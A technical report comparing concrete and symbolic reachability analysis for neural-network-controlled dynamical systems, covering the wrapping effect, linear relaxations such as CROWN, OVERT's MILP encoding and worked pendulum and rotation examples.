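# Concrete and symbolic reachability analysis of neural feedback systems, and how each handles dependence between states and time steps

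## Neural feedback systems and their reachable sets

A neural feedback system is a dynamical system controlled by a neural network. At each time step, the network maps the current state to a control input, and the two together determine the next state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical uses. Such a system is also called a "neural feedback loop" or "neural network control system".

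Reachability analysis can prove such a system safe by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from given starting states, and checking that this set contains no dangerous states. Concrete analysis computes an explicit set after every time step, such as one interval for each state variable, and uses only that set to compute the next one. Symbolic analysis keeps several steps together as one system of relations and computes an explicit set only at the end. Symbolic analysis is usually slower but gives tighter sets, because it retains more information about how states depend on one another.

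Simulation takes less computation than either, but it can miss rare failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran 5,000 random trajectories of a small system that switches between four modes, and only six entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

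### The closed loop

Let x(t) be the state at time step t, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The controller c turns the state into a control input, and the dynamics f turn state and input into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t)))

It is convenient to write h(x) for f(x, c(x)), so that one application of h is one trip around the loop.

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, the paper behind much of the vocabulary in this field, use an inverted pendulum as their running example. Its state has two components, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and the control input u is a torque at the pivot. With their values (mass 0.5, length 0.5, gravity 1.0, time step 0.1) the update reads:

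θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 sin θ(t) + 8 u(t))

The torque u(t) = c(θ(t), ω(t)) comes from a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, which Sidrane and colleagues trained to imitate a conventional optimal controller. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(z, 0), a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of its input plus a constant as long as no neuron switches between z > 0 and z ≤ 0. The pendulum starts with an angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and a velocity between 0 and 0.2, and the task is to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. The proof must handle both the smooth nonlinearity of the sine in the physics and the many kinks in the network.

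Some definitions add a disturbance. For example, the car model in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) allows an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in the equation for the car's speed. Each state then has a set of possible successors, and the definitions below carry over with that change.

### Exact reachable sets, and why they are mostly out of reach

Given a set X₀ of initial states, the exact t-step reachable set contains every state the system can be in after t steps. It can be written as hᵗ(X₀), the result of applying h t times to each member of X₀. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) instead defines it as the set of all x(t) such that x(t) = h(x(t−1)), x(t−1) = h(x(t−2)), and so on back to some x(0) in X₀. The two definitions give the same set, but the second keeps the intermediate states as variables, and symbolic analysis starts from it.

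With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether the loop ever reaches a given target. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant that only copies the control input into the next state. Their proof uses two-counter machines, whose programs can only raise a counter, lower it, or jump to another line when it is zero. Whether such a program halts is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network with six hidden layers that takes the current program line and the two counters as inputs and executes one instruction per pass. The loop then reaches the STOP line exactly when the program halts. The construction starts from a single point, so the problem is undecidable even with only one initial state.

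That argument no longer applies when the number of steps is fixed. From a single starting state, one could simply run the system. The difficulty is handling infinitely many starting states at once, which is hard even for the network alone. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a result of Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input from one polyhedron (a region defined by linear inequalities) leads a ReLU network to an output in another. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, accordingly call exact reachable sets for the closed loop NP-hard to calculate.

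Although the problem is NP-hard, exact reachable sets can be computed for systems with linear dynamics and a ReLU controller. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so if the initial set is a polyhedron, every later state set is also such a union. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, represent these sets exactly with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and binary variables. However, the number of polyhedra can grow very quickly. When Sidrane and colleagues ran NNV, a rival tool that propagates polytopes, on a benchmark with four state variables, it was tracking nearly two million polytopes by the eighth step, even in its approximate mode.

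Smooth nonlinear dynamics also make the reachable sets non-polyhedral. The sine in the pendulum equation bends the flat faces of a set, and the next step applies the network and the sine to the curved pieces. After a few steps, the set has no convenient finite description. Sidrane and Tumova conclude that arbitrary smooth dynamics require approximation.

### What an overapproximation can prove

An overapproximation of a set contains the whole set and possibly more. Let Rₜ be an overapproximation of the exact set hᵗ(X₀), and let A be the set of unsafe states. If Rₜ and A have no state in common, then neither do hᵗ(X₀) and A, so the system is safe at step t. This proof holds however loose Rₜ is.

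If Rₜ touches A, the system may or may not be able to reach the shared states, because the approximation may have added them. Sidrane and colleagues call a violation that exists only because of the approximation a spurious counterexample. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a medical example without a neural network. They computed enclosures of a diabetic patient's blood glucose over 24 hours under two settings of an automatic insulin pump. Under one setting, the enclosure stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves the bound. Under the other, it did not, and the analysis did not determine whether the patient's glucose could really rise that high.

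Most specifications in this field are reach-avoid specifications, which require that no trajectory enters the unsafe set at any step up to a horizon T and that every trajectory enters a goal set G at some step up to T. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) verifies both by checking that Rₜ misses the unsafe set at every step and lies wholly inside G for at least one step. If either check fails, the result is "inconclusive", not "unsafe".

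The goal check is stricter than the reach property it establishes. Suppose the trajectory from one starting state is in G only at step 8, and the trajectory from another only at step 9. Both reach G, so the property holds, but the check fails even with exact reachable sets because the two trajectories are never in G at the same step.

A single actual trajectory that enters the unsafe set proves a system unsafe, which no overapproximation can do. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool on twelve instances from an annual competition for verification software and, by sampling trajectories, found four specifications that do not hold.

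### Measuring tightness

A loose overapproximation can prevent a tool from proving that a safe system is safe, so researchers compare tools by tightness. Sidrane and Tumova measure tightness by dividing the size of the overapproximation by the size of the exact set, with 1 as the ideal. For a whole run, they add up each of the two sizes over all steps before dividing. Size can mean either volume or radius, which is the sum of a box's half-lengths along all axes.

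The two measures can differ widely on the same result. On a car benchmark with four state variables, one-step concrete analysis had an error of 37.7 by volume and 1.88 by radius. Volume multiplies the excess along every axis, so a box twice as long as it should be in each of four dimensions has sixteen times the correct volume. Radius is less sensitive to this excess, but it adds quantities in different units, such as metres and radians.

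Both ratios require the exact reachable set, which nobody can compute, so Sidrane and Tumova use the smallest box around a million sampled states instead. The samples may miss extreme states, which makes the reported error too large. The exact set may also fill only part of its box, which makes the reported error too small. In that case, a ratio near 1 means that the computed set is about as tight as a box can be, even though much of it is unreachable. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, avoids the need for an exact set by comparing tools only on the volume of the last set. This ranks the tools but does not show how far any of them is from the exact set.

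### Discrete and continuous time

Sidrane and colleagues derived the step-by-step pendulum equations above from a differential equation by assuming that the rates of change stay constant during each tenth of a second. Many related papers analyze the differential equation directly. In these papers, the network reads the state at regular instants, the plant moves continuously in between, and the analyst computes a flowpipe, which encloses the states at all times, not just at the sampling instants. *POLAR-Express* (2023) is one tool that does this.

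A discrete-time proof applies only to the discrete-time model, so it does not show what a physical pendulum does between steps or how far the model deviates from the differential equation. Sidrane and colleagues regard discrete-time and continuous-time analysis as fundamentally different problems and do not compare their tool with continuous-time ones. Akinwande and colleagues ran continuous-time benchmarks in discretised form, but warn that good performance in one setting does not automatically transfer to the other. The rest of this report considers only discrete time.

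### Two ways to take two steps

Let R(X) be the box that a bounding method returns for one step from the set X, so that R(X) contains h(X). Concrete analysis computes a box for the first step and then bounds the second step starting from that box, which gives R(R(X₀)). Symbolic analysis composes h with itself and computes a box only for the final result. Let R²(X₀) be that box, where the 2 counts the copies of h in the composition.

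If reachable sets were computed exactly, concrete and symbolic analysis would give the same result, because h(h(X₀)) is the same set whether or not one computes h(X₀) first. The results can differ because R(X₀) contains states that the system cannot reach. Concrete analysis moves those states forward along with the real ones and then encloses the result again, so the error grows with each repetition, which is known as the wrapping effect. Symbolic analysis avoids the intermediate box but has to handle t copies of the network and the dynamics to look t steps ahead. Symbolic analysis is usually tighter, but Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, found a bounding method for which it is not tighter than concrete analysis.

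The terms "concrete" and "symbolic" come from the 2021 OVERT preprint, which Sidrane and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. In their usage, a concrete reachable set is an explicit set, such as 1.56 ≤ x ≤ 4.67, and concretising means computing such a set. The symbolic approach carries an implicit description through several steps and concretises at the last one. They call a mixture of the two approaches "hybrid-symbolic". The paper also uses "concrete system" in an unrelated, older sense from formal verification, to mean the original system as opposed to its simplified model.

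Chen and colleagues use the terms "recursive" and "one-shot", and note that their one-shot framework is what OVERT calls symbolic. Usage is not entirely consistent across papers. In *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), "recursive" analysis advances in blocks of several unrolled steps, which would be hybrid-symbolic in OVERT's terminology. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls the concrete method "one-step" and keeps "one-shot" for a single calculation over the entire horizon.

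### Three kinds of dependence

A box records the range of each state variable but not which values occur together, so it loses the dependence between state variables. For example, after one step the pendulum's angle lies between 1 and 1.22 radians. The value 1.22 arises only from the starting state with angle 1.2 and velocity 0.2, so only one new velocity can occur with it. A box around the reachable set, however, pairs 1.22 with every velocity in the interval.

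Within a single step, the control also depends on the state. Many tools first compute the range of torques the network can produce over the current set, then apply the dynamics to every pairing of a state in the set with a torque in the range. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that this scheme is easy to build from existing software but ignores the relationship between control inputs and plant states, and that the bounds can be loose when the dynamics are nonlinear or the initial set is large. In a sense, a good controller makes the loss worse. It applies more opposing torque the further the pendulum leans, so torque and gravity partly cancel, and an analysis that pairs the smallest torque with the largest lean misses this cancellation.

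Dependence between time steps is less obvious, because the next state depends only on the present one. If the stored set at step 1 were exact, forgetting which starting state each member came from would lose no precision. But the stored set is an enclosure, and some of its members cannot be reached from any starting state. Keeping the relation x(1) = h(x(0)) in the problem rules those members out, but replacing it with a box removes that constraint. In the terms of Akinwande and colleagues, concrete analysis with boxes discards the correlations across coordinates and time at every step, while symbolic analysis preserves them.

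## Concrete analysis, one step at a time

Concrete analysis with boxes repeats one short calculation. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, set it out for systems whose plant, the part outside the network, is linear. The same steps apply to other plants:

1. Take a box that contains every state the system can be in at step t.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output that hold everywhere in the box.
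3. From those bounds and the dynamics, compute a minimum and a maximum for each state variable at step t+1.
4. Use these numbers as the sides of a new box, discard everything else, and repeat.

If the first box contains all the initial states and every bound is valid, then every later box contains all the states reachable at its step.

For the pendulum, the first step gives an angle between 1 and 1.22. Over the starting angles, 1 to 1.2, the sine lies between 0.841 and 0.932. If the network's torque lies between a and b, the next velocity therefore lies between 0.168 + 0.8a and 0.386 + 0.8b. The second step uses only these four bounds on the angle and velocity. They don't record which torque went with which angle, which new angle occurred with which new velocity, or which starting state led to either.

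### Losing the link between state and control

Consider a system with one state variable, the update x′ = x − u and the controller u = 0.5x, starting with x between −1 and 1. The true next state is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If an analysis keeps only the controller's range, which is also −0.5 to 0.5, it gets an upper bound of 1.5 by subtracting the smallest u from the largest x, and a lower bound of −1.5 by subtracting the largest u from the smallest x. The system could reach 1.5 only if the controller applied its output for x = −1 while the state was x = 1.

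The same mistake recurs at every step, so the computed range grows by half each time while the true range halves. After ten steps, the controller has brought the state within about 0.001 of zero, but the computed interval has diverged to about 58 on either side. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that such results arise because this scheme in effect treats the controller as an adversary.

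Everett and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the controller with linear functions of the state instead of constants. They use CROWN, an algorithm that puts a linear upper and a linear lower bound on each activation function in a network and combines them across the layers. The result is a linear relaxation of the whole controller:

Φx + β ≤ c(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in the current box

For linear dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu, substituting these bounds for u gives linear bounds on each next-state variable in terms of the current state alone. The upper bound on the next state uses the upper bound on the control where an entry of B is positive and the lower bound where it is negative.

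Suppose CROWN returns 0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 0.1 for the controller above. Then x − u lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, so the next state lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The extra 0.1 is the relaxation error. The large error is gone because x and −0.5x partly cancel before the analysis takes a range.

The range of a linear function over a box is also easy to compute. If the box has centre p and half-lengths ε₁, …, εₙ, the maximum of m·x + k over it is m·p + k + |m₁|ε₁ + … + |mₙ|εₙ. Everett and colleagues found that a five-step run took 0.017 seconds with this formula and 0.229 seconds with a linear-programming solver, and that both produced the same sets.

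They measured the benefit of the linear bounds using a double integrator, a point mass that moves along a line. Its state is its position and velocity, and its control is an acceleration. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons. The error in the table below is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

| Method | Network and dynamics | Runtime (s) | Error |
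|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | analysed separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | analysed separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | analysed together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | analysed together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-LP, initial set split into 16 | analysed together | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set split into 16 | analysed together | 670.26 | 12 |

The most informative comparison is between CL-CROWN and Reach-LP. Both run CROWN on the same network, but CL-CROWN reduces the result to a range of controls before applying the dynamics, whereas Reach-LP keeps the linear bounds. Keeping the linear bounds cut the error about 400-fold and took no extra time. Reach-SDP, an earlier method, computes tighter sets with semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation. These results are from 2021 and cover one small system, and the runtimes in particular are now mostly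 of historical interest.

### Nonlinear plants and interaction-aware intervals

When the plant is nonlinear, substituting the controller's bounds no longer gives a linear function of the state. Everett and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation to extend their method to polynomial dynamics, but they describe the sets it produced for an oscillator with a cubic term as relatively loose.

Interval analysis covers a wider class of plants. It uses inclusion functions, which take an interval for each input and return intervals that contain every possible output. The simplest kind, the natural inclusion function, replaces each operation in a formula with its interval version. It is quick and works for most formulas, but it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. For x − 0.5x with x between −1 and 1, it returns −1.5 to 1.5 again.

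Jafarpour and colleagues instead bound the partial derivatives of the plant over the box and combine them with the slopes of the network's linear bounds. In one dimension, if the plant has slope J in the state and K in the control, and the control has slope C in the state, then the closed loop has slope J + KC in the state. The method adds these terms before taking a range, so opposing effects cancel. They call this approach "interaction-based" and develop it in continuous time, but note that it needs only minor changes for discrete time.

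One of their examples shows how much the treatment of the controller matters even when everything is linear. Two state variables change at the rates

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

and the task is to find boxes, |x₁| ≤ a and |x₂| ≤ b, that no trajectory ever leaves. Consider the top edge, where x₂ = b:

- **Any control in the range:** At x₁ = 0, the analysis allows u = 3b, which really belongs to the opposite edge. Then x₂ rises at rate b and leaves the box. This happens for every choice of a and b, so the analysis certifies no box at all, although the system is stable.
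- **Only controls that occur on this edge:** The analysis now uses x₂ = b in the controller as well, but still treats the x₁ in the plant and the x₁ in the controller as unrelated. The fastest possible rise is a + 3a − 5b. This "interconnection-based" method certifies boxes with a/b between 1/2 and 5/4.
- **Plant and controller combined:** The terms x₁ and −3x₁ add up to −2x₁, so the fastest possible rise is 2a − 5b. The interaction-based method certifies boxes with a/b between 1/2 and 5/2.

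The edge-by-edge argument relies on continuous time, in which a trajectory must cross an edge to leave the box, but a discrete-time state can jump over it. The cancellation between x₁ and −3x₁ works in both settings. For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues show that their interaction-based bounds are the same as the closed-form bounds of Everett and colleagues.

They also prove that the interaction-based boxes are never looser than the interconnection-based ones for linear plants, but there is no such guarantee for nonlinear plants. On a bicycle model with four state variables, the interaction-based boxes were more accurate over short horizons but deteriorated over longer ones, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to looser bounds on the derivatives. Both methods' boxes contain the reachable set, so their intersection does too, and using it improved the bounds. Bounding the derivatives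 one variable at a time also tightened the boxes considerably, with little effect on runtime.

The current tool for this kind of analysis is immrax, a library for the Python framework JAX. It converts ordinary code for a function into code for an inclusion function, either natural or derivative-based (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024). Neither kind is always better. For the outputs (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with both inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the natural version returned bounds of 0 to 0.04 and −0.22 to 0.22. The basic derivative-based version returned looser bounds for both, −0.08 to 0.08 and −0.24 to 0.24.

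On the bicycle model, immrax took 0.011 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the group's older tool, ReachMM, took 0.048. With the initial set split into 1,296 cells, ReachMM took 55.8 seconds and immrax 11.1, and a graphics processor cut immrax's time to 0.2 seconds. The version that Harapanahalli and colleagues describe does not account for floating-point rounding, so its boxes could be slightly too small to contain every reachable state. A later paper, *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025), takes its inclusion functions from immrax and tightens the boxes by also tracking linear combinations of the state variables.

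### The wrapping effect

Reach-LP keeps the link between state and control, but its error on the double integrator was still 1,590. If the excess is equal in both directions, each side of the box is about 40 times too long. Part of the error comes from CROWN, whose linear bounds must hold over the whole box and loosen as the box grows, but boxes can grow even when every bound is exact.

A closed loop that rotates the plane by 45° at each step shows this most clearly:

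x₁′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

x₂′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

A neural feedback system behaves in exactly this way if the plant computes the first line and sets x₂′ = u, where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is the network's output. A ReLU network can compute this output without error because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0).

If the analysis starts from the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1, and every minimum and maximum is exact, the largest value of x₁′ is √2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. By symmetry, both new variables range from −√2 to √2. The exact reachable set is the original square rotated by 45°, with an area of 4, while the box around it has an area of 8.

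The box adds unreachable states at its four corners. The corner (√2, √2) is at distance 2 from the origin, but no reachable state is farther away than √2. Some reachable states have a first coordinate of √2 and others have a second coordinate of √2, but none has both. The next step rotates the corner to (0, 2), so the second box has a half-width of 2. By then the exact set is again the original square, with a half-width of 1.

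Each step multiplies the half-width of the box by √2, so after ten steps the half-width is 32 and the area is 4,096. The exact set keeps its area of 4, and after ten steps it coincides with the initial square. Composing the ten rotations before computing a range gives a single 90° turn, so x₁(10) = −x₂(0) and the range of x₁ is −1 to 1.

This growth is the wrapping effect, for which Sidrane and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Neumaier. Tighter one-step bounds cannot remove it here, because the bounds are already exact.

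Shorter time steps do not help either. A rotation by an angle φ of at most 90° multiplies the half-width by cos φ + sin φ. One step of 45° multiplies it by 1.41, but nine steps of 5° multiply it by about 2.06, because the analysis wraps the set nine times instead of once. For a full turn, eight steps of 45° give a factor of 16, and the factor approaches 535 as the steps become very short. Four steps of 90° cause no growth, because each turns the square onto itself.

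The same calculation works for any linear closed loop x′ = Mx and any box centred on the origin with half-widths r. Let |M| be M with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Exact one-step bounds turn r into |M|r, so after t steps concrete analysis gives half-widths |M|ᵗr. The smallest box around the exact set has half-widths |Mᵗ|r. Concrete analysis takes absolute values at every step, which prevents positive and negative effects in different steps from cancelling, whereas the calculation for the smallest box takes them once, after any cancellation.

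### When concrete analysis loses nothing

Concrete analysis is exact when the system has one state variable, the closed loop is continuous and the bounds are exact. A continuous function maps an interval onto an interval, so every value between the minimum and the maximum is reachable. The next step therefore starts from the exact reachable set, and the same argument applies again. ReLU networks are continuous, so the closed loop is continuous whenever the plant is.

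The wrapping effect therefore requires either a second state variable or inexact bounds. In the one-variable system x′ = x − u, the computed range grew because the analysis ignored the link between x and u. The rotation's box grew even with exact bounds, since the analysis ignored the link between x₁ and x₂.

A second variable causes no growth if raising any current variable never lowers any next variable. The trajectories that start at the lowest and highest corners of the initial box then give the lowest and highest corners of the smallest possible box at every step. In the linear case, M has no negative entries, so |M|ᵗ and |Mᵗ| are the same.

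Feedback control often breaks this condition. The double integrator without a controller satisfies it, since a higher position or velocity never lowers the next position or velocity. A controller that pushes the mass back towards zero makes the next velocity fall as the position rises, which introduces a negative entry.

Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even the tightest inclusion function can lead to an error proportional to the size of the initial set. In the rotation example, an initial half-width of 0.1 grows to 3.2 after ten steps, and an initial half-width of 1 grows to 32. This is one reason to split the initial set into smaller cells. Another remedy is a richer shape than a box, such as the adjustable "parametopes" of *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025).

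### How contraction hides the error

Many controllers shrink the set of possible states over time, and this can mask the wrapping effect. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45° and also halves all distances. Each step then multiplies the half-width of the box by 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. After ten steps it is 0.031, while the half-width of the exact set is 0.001. The box is still 32 times too wide, as before, but the excess is only 0.03. The proof succeeds unless an unsafe state lies that close to the exact set.

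If each step multiplies distances by 0.8 instead, the exact set still shrinks to a half-width of 0.11 after ten steps. But the box's half-width is multiplied by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, at each step, so it grows to 3.4. The system is stable in both cases, but it contracts fast enough to outweigh the wrapping only in the first.

Contraction also limits the error that builds up from inexact bounds. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing half-width by a factor q below 1 and adds at most e through relaxation. The total contribution of these additions then never exceeds e/(1 − q), which is about 3.4e for q = 0.71. If q is 1 or more, the additions can accumulate without limit. A concrete method that works well on strongly damped systems may therefore fail on lightly damped, oscillating ones.

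### Cost

In exchange for these losses, each query stays small, with one copy of the network and one of the dynamics however long the horizon. Each step passes on only two numbers per state variable. A run of T steps on a system with n state variables needs T relaxations of the network and 2nT minimisations or maximisations. If the queries take about the same time, the total time grows linearly with T.

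Everett and colleagues computed 12 successive boxes for a quadrotor with six state variables in 0.11 seconds. A model of a component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, took about 25 seconds. The number of layers also had little effect on runtime. For a network with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds on the double integrator, whereas Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds.

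The assumption that each query takes the same time is reasonable for CROWN, because the number of operations depends on the size of the network and not on the width of the box. It is less safe for exact solvers, which may have to consider both phases of every unstable ReLU, a unit whose input can be either positive or negative over the current box. A wider box usually leaves more units unstable, so the wrapping effect can slow later queries as well as loosen their bounds.

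## Symbolic analysis by optimising over the whole trajectory

Symbolic analysis avoids repeated wrapping by leaving out the intermediate boxes. In the version Sidrane and colleagues developed for OVERT, a system of constraints describes the whole trajectory from the initial state to the final one. An optimisation solver then finds the smallest and largest values that each final state variable can take.

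The constraints form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, 0 or 1). Because the sine in the pendulum's dynamics is curved, OVERT bounds it with straight lines. Each ReLU has a kink, which OVERT represents exactly using 0-or-1 variables.

### Replacing the sine with straight lines

OVERT first rewrites the dynamics as a chain of simple equations, each with at most one nonlinear function of one variable. The pendulum needs only one new variable, v, for the sine:

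ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 v(t) + 8 u(t)), with v(t) = sin θ(t)

Products take more work because OVERT turns each one into three nonlinear functions. It uses the identity xy = exp(log x + log y), after shifting x and y so that both logarithms exist.

The next step replaces each nonlinear equation with a lower and an upper bound. Over the pendulum's starting angles, 1 to 1.2 radians, the sine curve is concave, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it and a tangent lies above it. The line between the two ends and the tangent at the midpoint give, after rounding outwards:

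0.841 + 0.453 (θ − 1) ≤ v ≤ 0.846 + 0.454 (θ − 1)

These bounds are about 0.005 apart at every angle, whereas the plain interval for the sine, 0.841 to 0.932, is 0.09 wide. The sloping bounds also keep the link between the sine and the angle, so a larger θ forces a larger v.

Several short segments bound a curve more tightly than one long one. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. When the segments join points on the curve, the curve's slope at each breakpoint must therefore equal the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. In an example from Sidrane and colleagues, two segments bound the sine from below between 0 and π/2 radians. They meet at 0.881 radians, where the sine's slope is 0.64, the same as the slope of the straight line joining the curve's two endpoints.

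Where a curve changes from convex to concave, as the sine does at 0, OVERT bounds each part separately. It also moves all bounds outwards by a small margin to allow for rounding errors. A bound with several segments is not linear, but OVERT writes it as a combination of max and min functions, which a MILP can represent in much the same way as a ReLU.

### One binary variable for each ReLU

A ReLU computes y = max(z, 0). Suppose that z lies between a negative number lo and a positive number hi. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent the unit with a switch s and these constraints:

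- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ hi · s
- y ≤ z − lo · (1 − s)
- s is 0 or 1

If s = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y cannot be negative, neither can z. If s = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z means z cannot be positive. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, y) that the ReLU can produce.

A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch, because it always computes y = z or always computes y = 0. Tight values for lo and hi therefore remove switches, and they also help the solver with the switches that remain. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the bounds for a network that classifies handwritten digits using all possible images, instead of only the slightly altered images they wanted to check, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

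OVERT can also handle networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, by bounding each one with line segments, as it does the sine. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a network with 25 neurons but do not expect it to scale as well as the ReLU encoding.

### One copy for each time step

To look two steps ahead, OVERT writes the constraints out twice. For the pendulum, the dynamics become:

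θ(1) = θ(0) + 0.1 ω(0)

ω(1) = ω(0) + 0.1 (2 v(0) + 8 u(0))

θ(2) = θ(1) + 0.1 ω(1)

ω(2) = ω(1) + 0.1 (2 v(1) + 8 u(1))

The full program also contains the ranges of the initial angle and velocity, the bounds on v(0) and v(1), and one copy of the network's constraints for each of u(0) and u(1). Writing out the steps in this way is called unrolling. The solver minimises and maximises θ(2) and then ω(2), and the four results are the sides of the final box. A system with n state variables needs 2n such problems to get the box at a given step, however far ahead it is.

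The program preserves dependence because the variables θ(1) and ω(1) appear in both copies. A solution must give each variable a single value, so the state that leaves the first step is the state that enters the second. Concrete analysis would solve the two copies as separate problems, and the second could then combine any θ(1) in its interval with any ω(1) in its interval.

The 45° rotation from the previous section shows the difference. Concrete analysis got a half-width of 2 after two steps because it combined x₁(1) = √2 with x₂(1) = −√2. In the unrolled program, x₁(1) can equal √2 only if the trajectory starts at x₁(0) = 1 and x₂(0) = −1, and then x₂(1) = 0. The solver therefore cannot combine the two values, and it finds the true maximum, 1.

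A one-step MILP uses the same state variables in the dynamics and the network, so it keeps the link between state and control. Concrete analysis can use such one-step programs too. Unrolling also keeps the dependence between state variables at the intermediate steps, and between those steps and the initial state.

### Why a concrete pass comes first

The sine bounds above hold only for angles between 1 and 1.2. To bound the sine at step 5, OVERT needs a range that contains every possible θ(5), and each ReLU at step 5 needs values for lo and hi. But the analysis has not yet computed where the state can be at step 5.

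OVERT first runs a concrete analysis to find a box containing the possible states at the start of each step, and builds that step's bounds over the box. It then combines the constraints from all the steps into one optimisation problem and solves it with the starting state restricted to the initial set.

The final program uses the boxes only as the domains on which the bounds are valid. A state in a box can appear in a solution only if it is also the successor of an earlier state.

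The tightness of the concrete boxes therefore affects the symbolic result. Doubling the range of an angle roughly quadruples the gap between the sine and a one-segment bound. If the boxes grow through wrapping, the symbolic program gets looser bounds and more switches for unstable ReLUs. OVERT limits this loss by restarting from a symbolic set every few steps.

### Why the symbolic set lies inside the concrete one

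If both analyses use the same bounds at every step and solve their optimisation problems exactly, the symbolic set is never larger than the concrete one. We can prove this by a short induction.

Let C(0) be the initial set X₀ and C(t) the concrete box at step t. Let F(t) be the set of all pairs (x, x′) that satisfy the constraints for the step from t to t+1. Then:

- C(t+1) is the smallest box that contains every x′ for which some x in C(t) gives a pair (x, x′) in F(t).
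- The symbolic set S(T) is the smallest box that contains the final state of every sequence x(0), x(1), …, x(T) that starts in X₀ and has each pair (x(t), x(t+1)) in F(t).

The initial state x(0) of any such sequence is in C(0), because C(0) is X₀. If x(t) is in C(t), then x(t+1) is in C(t+1) by definition, because the pair (x(t), x(t+1)) is in F(t). By induction, x(T) is in C(T) for every such sequence, so C(T) is a box that contains all the final states. S(T) is the smallest such box, so it lies inside C(T).

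A similar induction shows that S(T) contains every state the real system can reach. A real trajectory starts in C(0). If it is in C(t) at step t, the bounds for that step are valid, so the transition to x(t+1) satisfies the constraints and x(t+1) is in C(t+1). Every real trajectory therefore satisfies all the constraints of the symbolic program.

Chen and colleagues prove the containment for a wider class of methods, which they call separable. A separable method bounds the final state by solving an optimisation problem in which each operation has its own constraints and no two operations share auxiliary variables. The MILP encoding is one example.

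Both conditions of the proof matter in practice, because a symbolic analysis can produce a larger set than a concrete one if it uses coarser bounds or stops the solver early.

### The error that remains

The error in the bounds on the dynamics remains after unrolling. At each step, v(t) can be anywhere between its two bounds, so the program allows trajectories that the real pendulum cannot follow. On the starting set, the gap of 0.005 allows an error of up to 0.001 radians per second in the next velocity. Later steps carry this error forward and add to it.

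Bounding each nonlinear function separately also loses some dependence. The car model uses both the sine and the cosine of its heading, and the separate bounds allow both values to be slightly too high for the same heading. When OVERT splits a product into two logarithms and an exponential, each can add an error.

The last source of error is the final box, since even the smallest box around a rotated square has unreachable corners. The symbolic method makes this error only once, because it does not use the box to compute another step.

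### Worst-case cost

Each time step adds about the same number of variables and constraints, so the program's size grows linearly with the horizon, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. If the solution sets a switch to, say, 0.4, the solver creates two new problems, one with that switch fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, and repeats the process on each. It drops a branch as soon as it can tell from the linear program that the branch cannot improve on the best solution so far.

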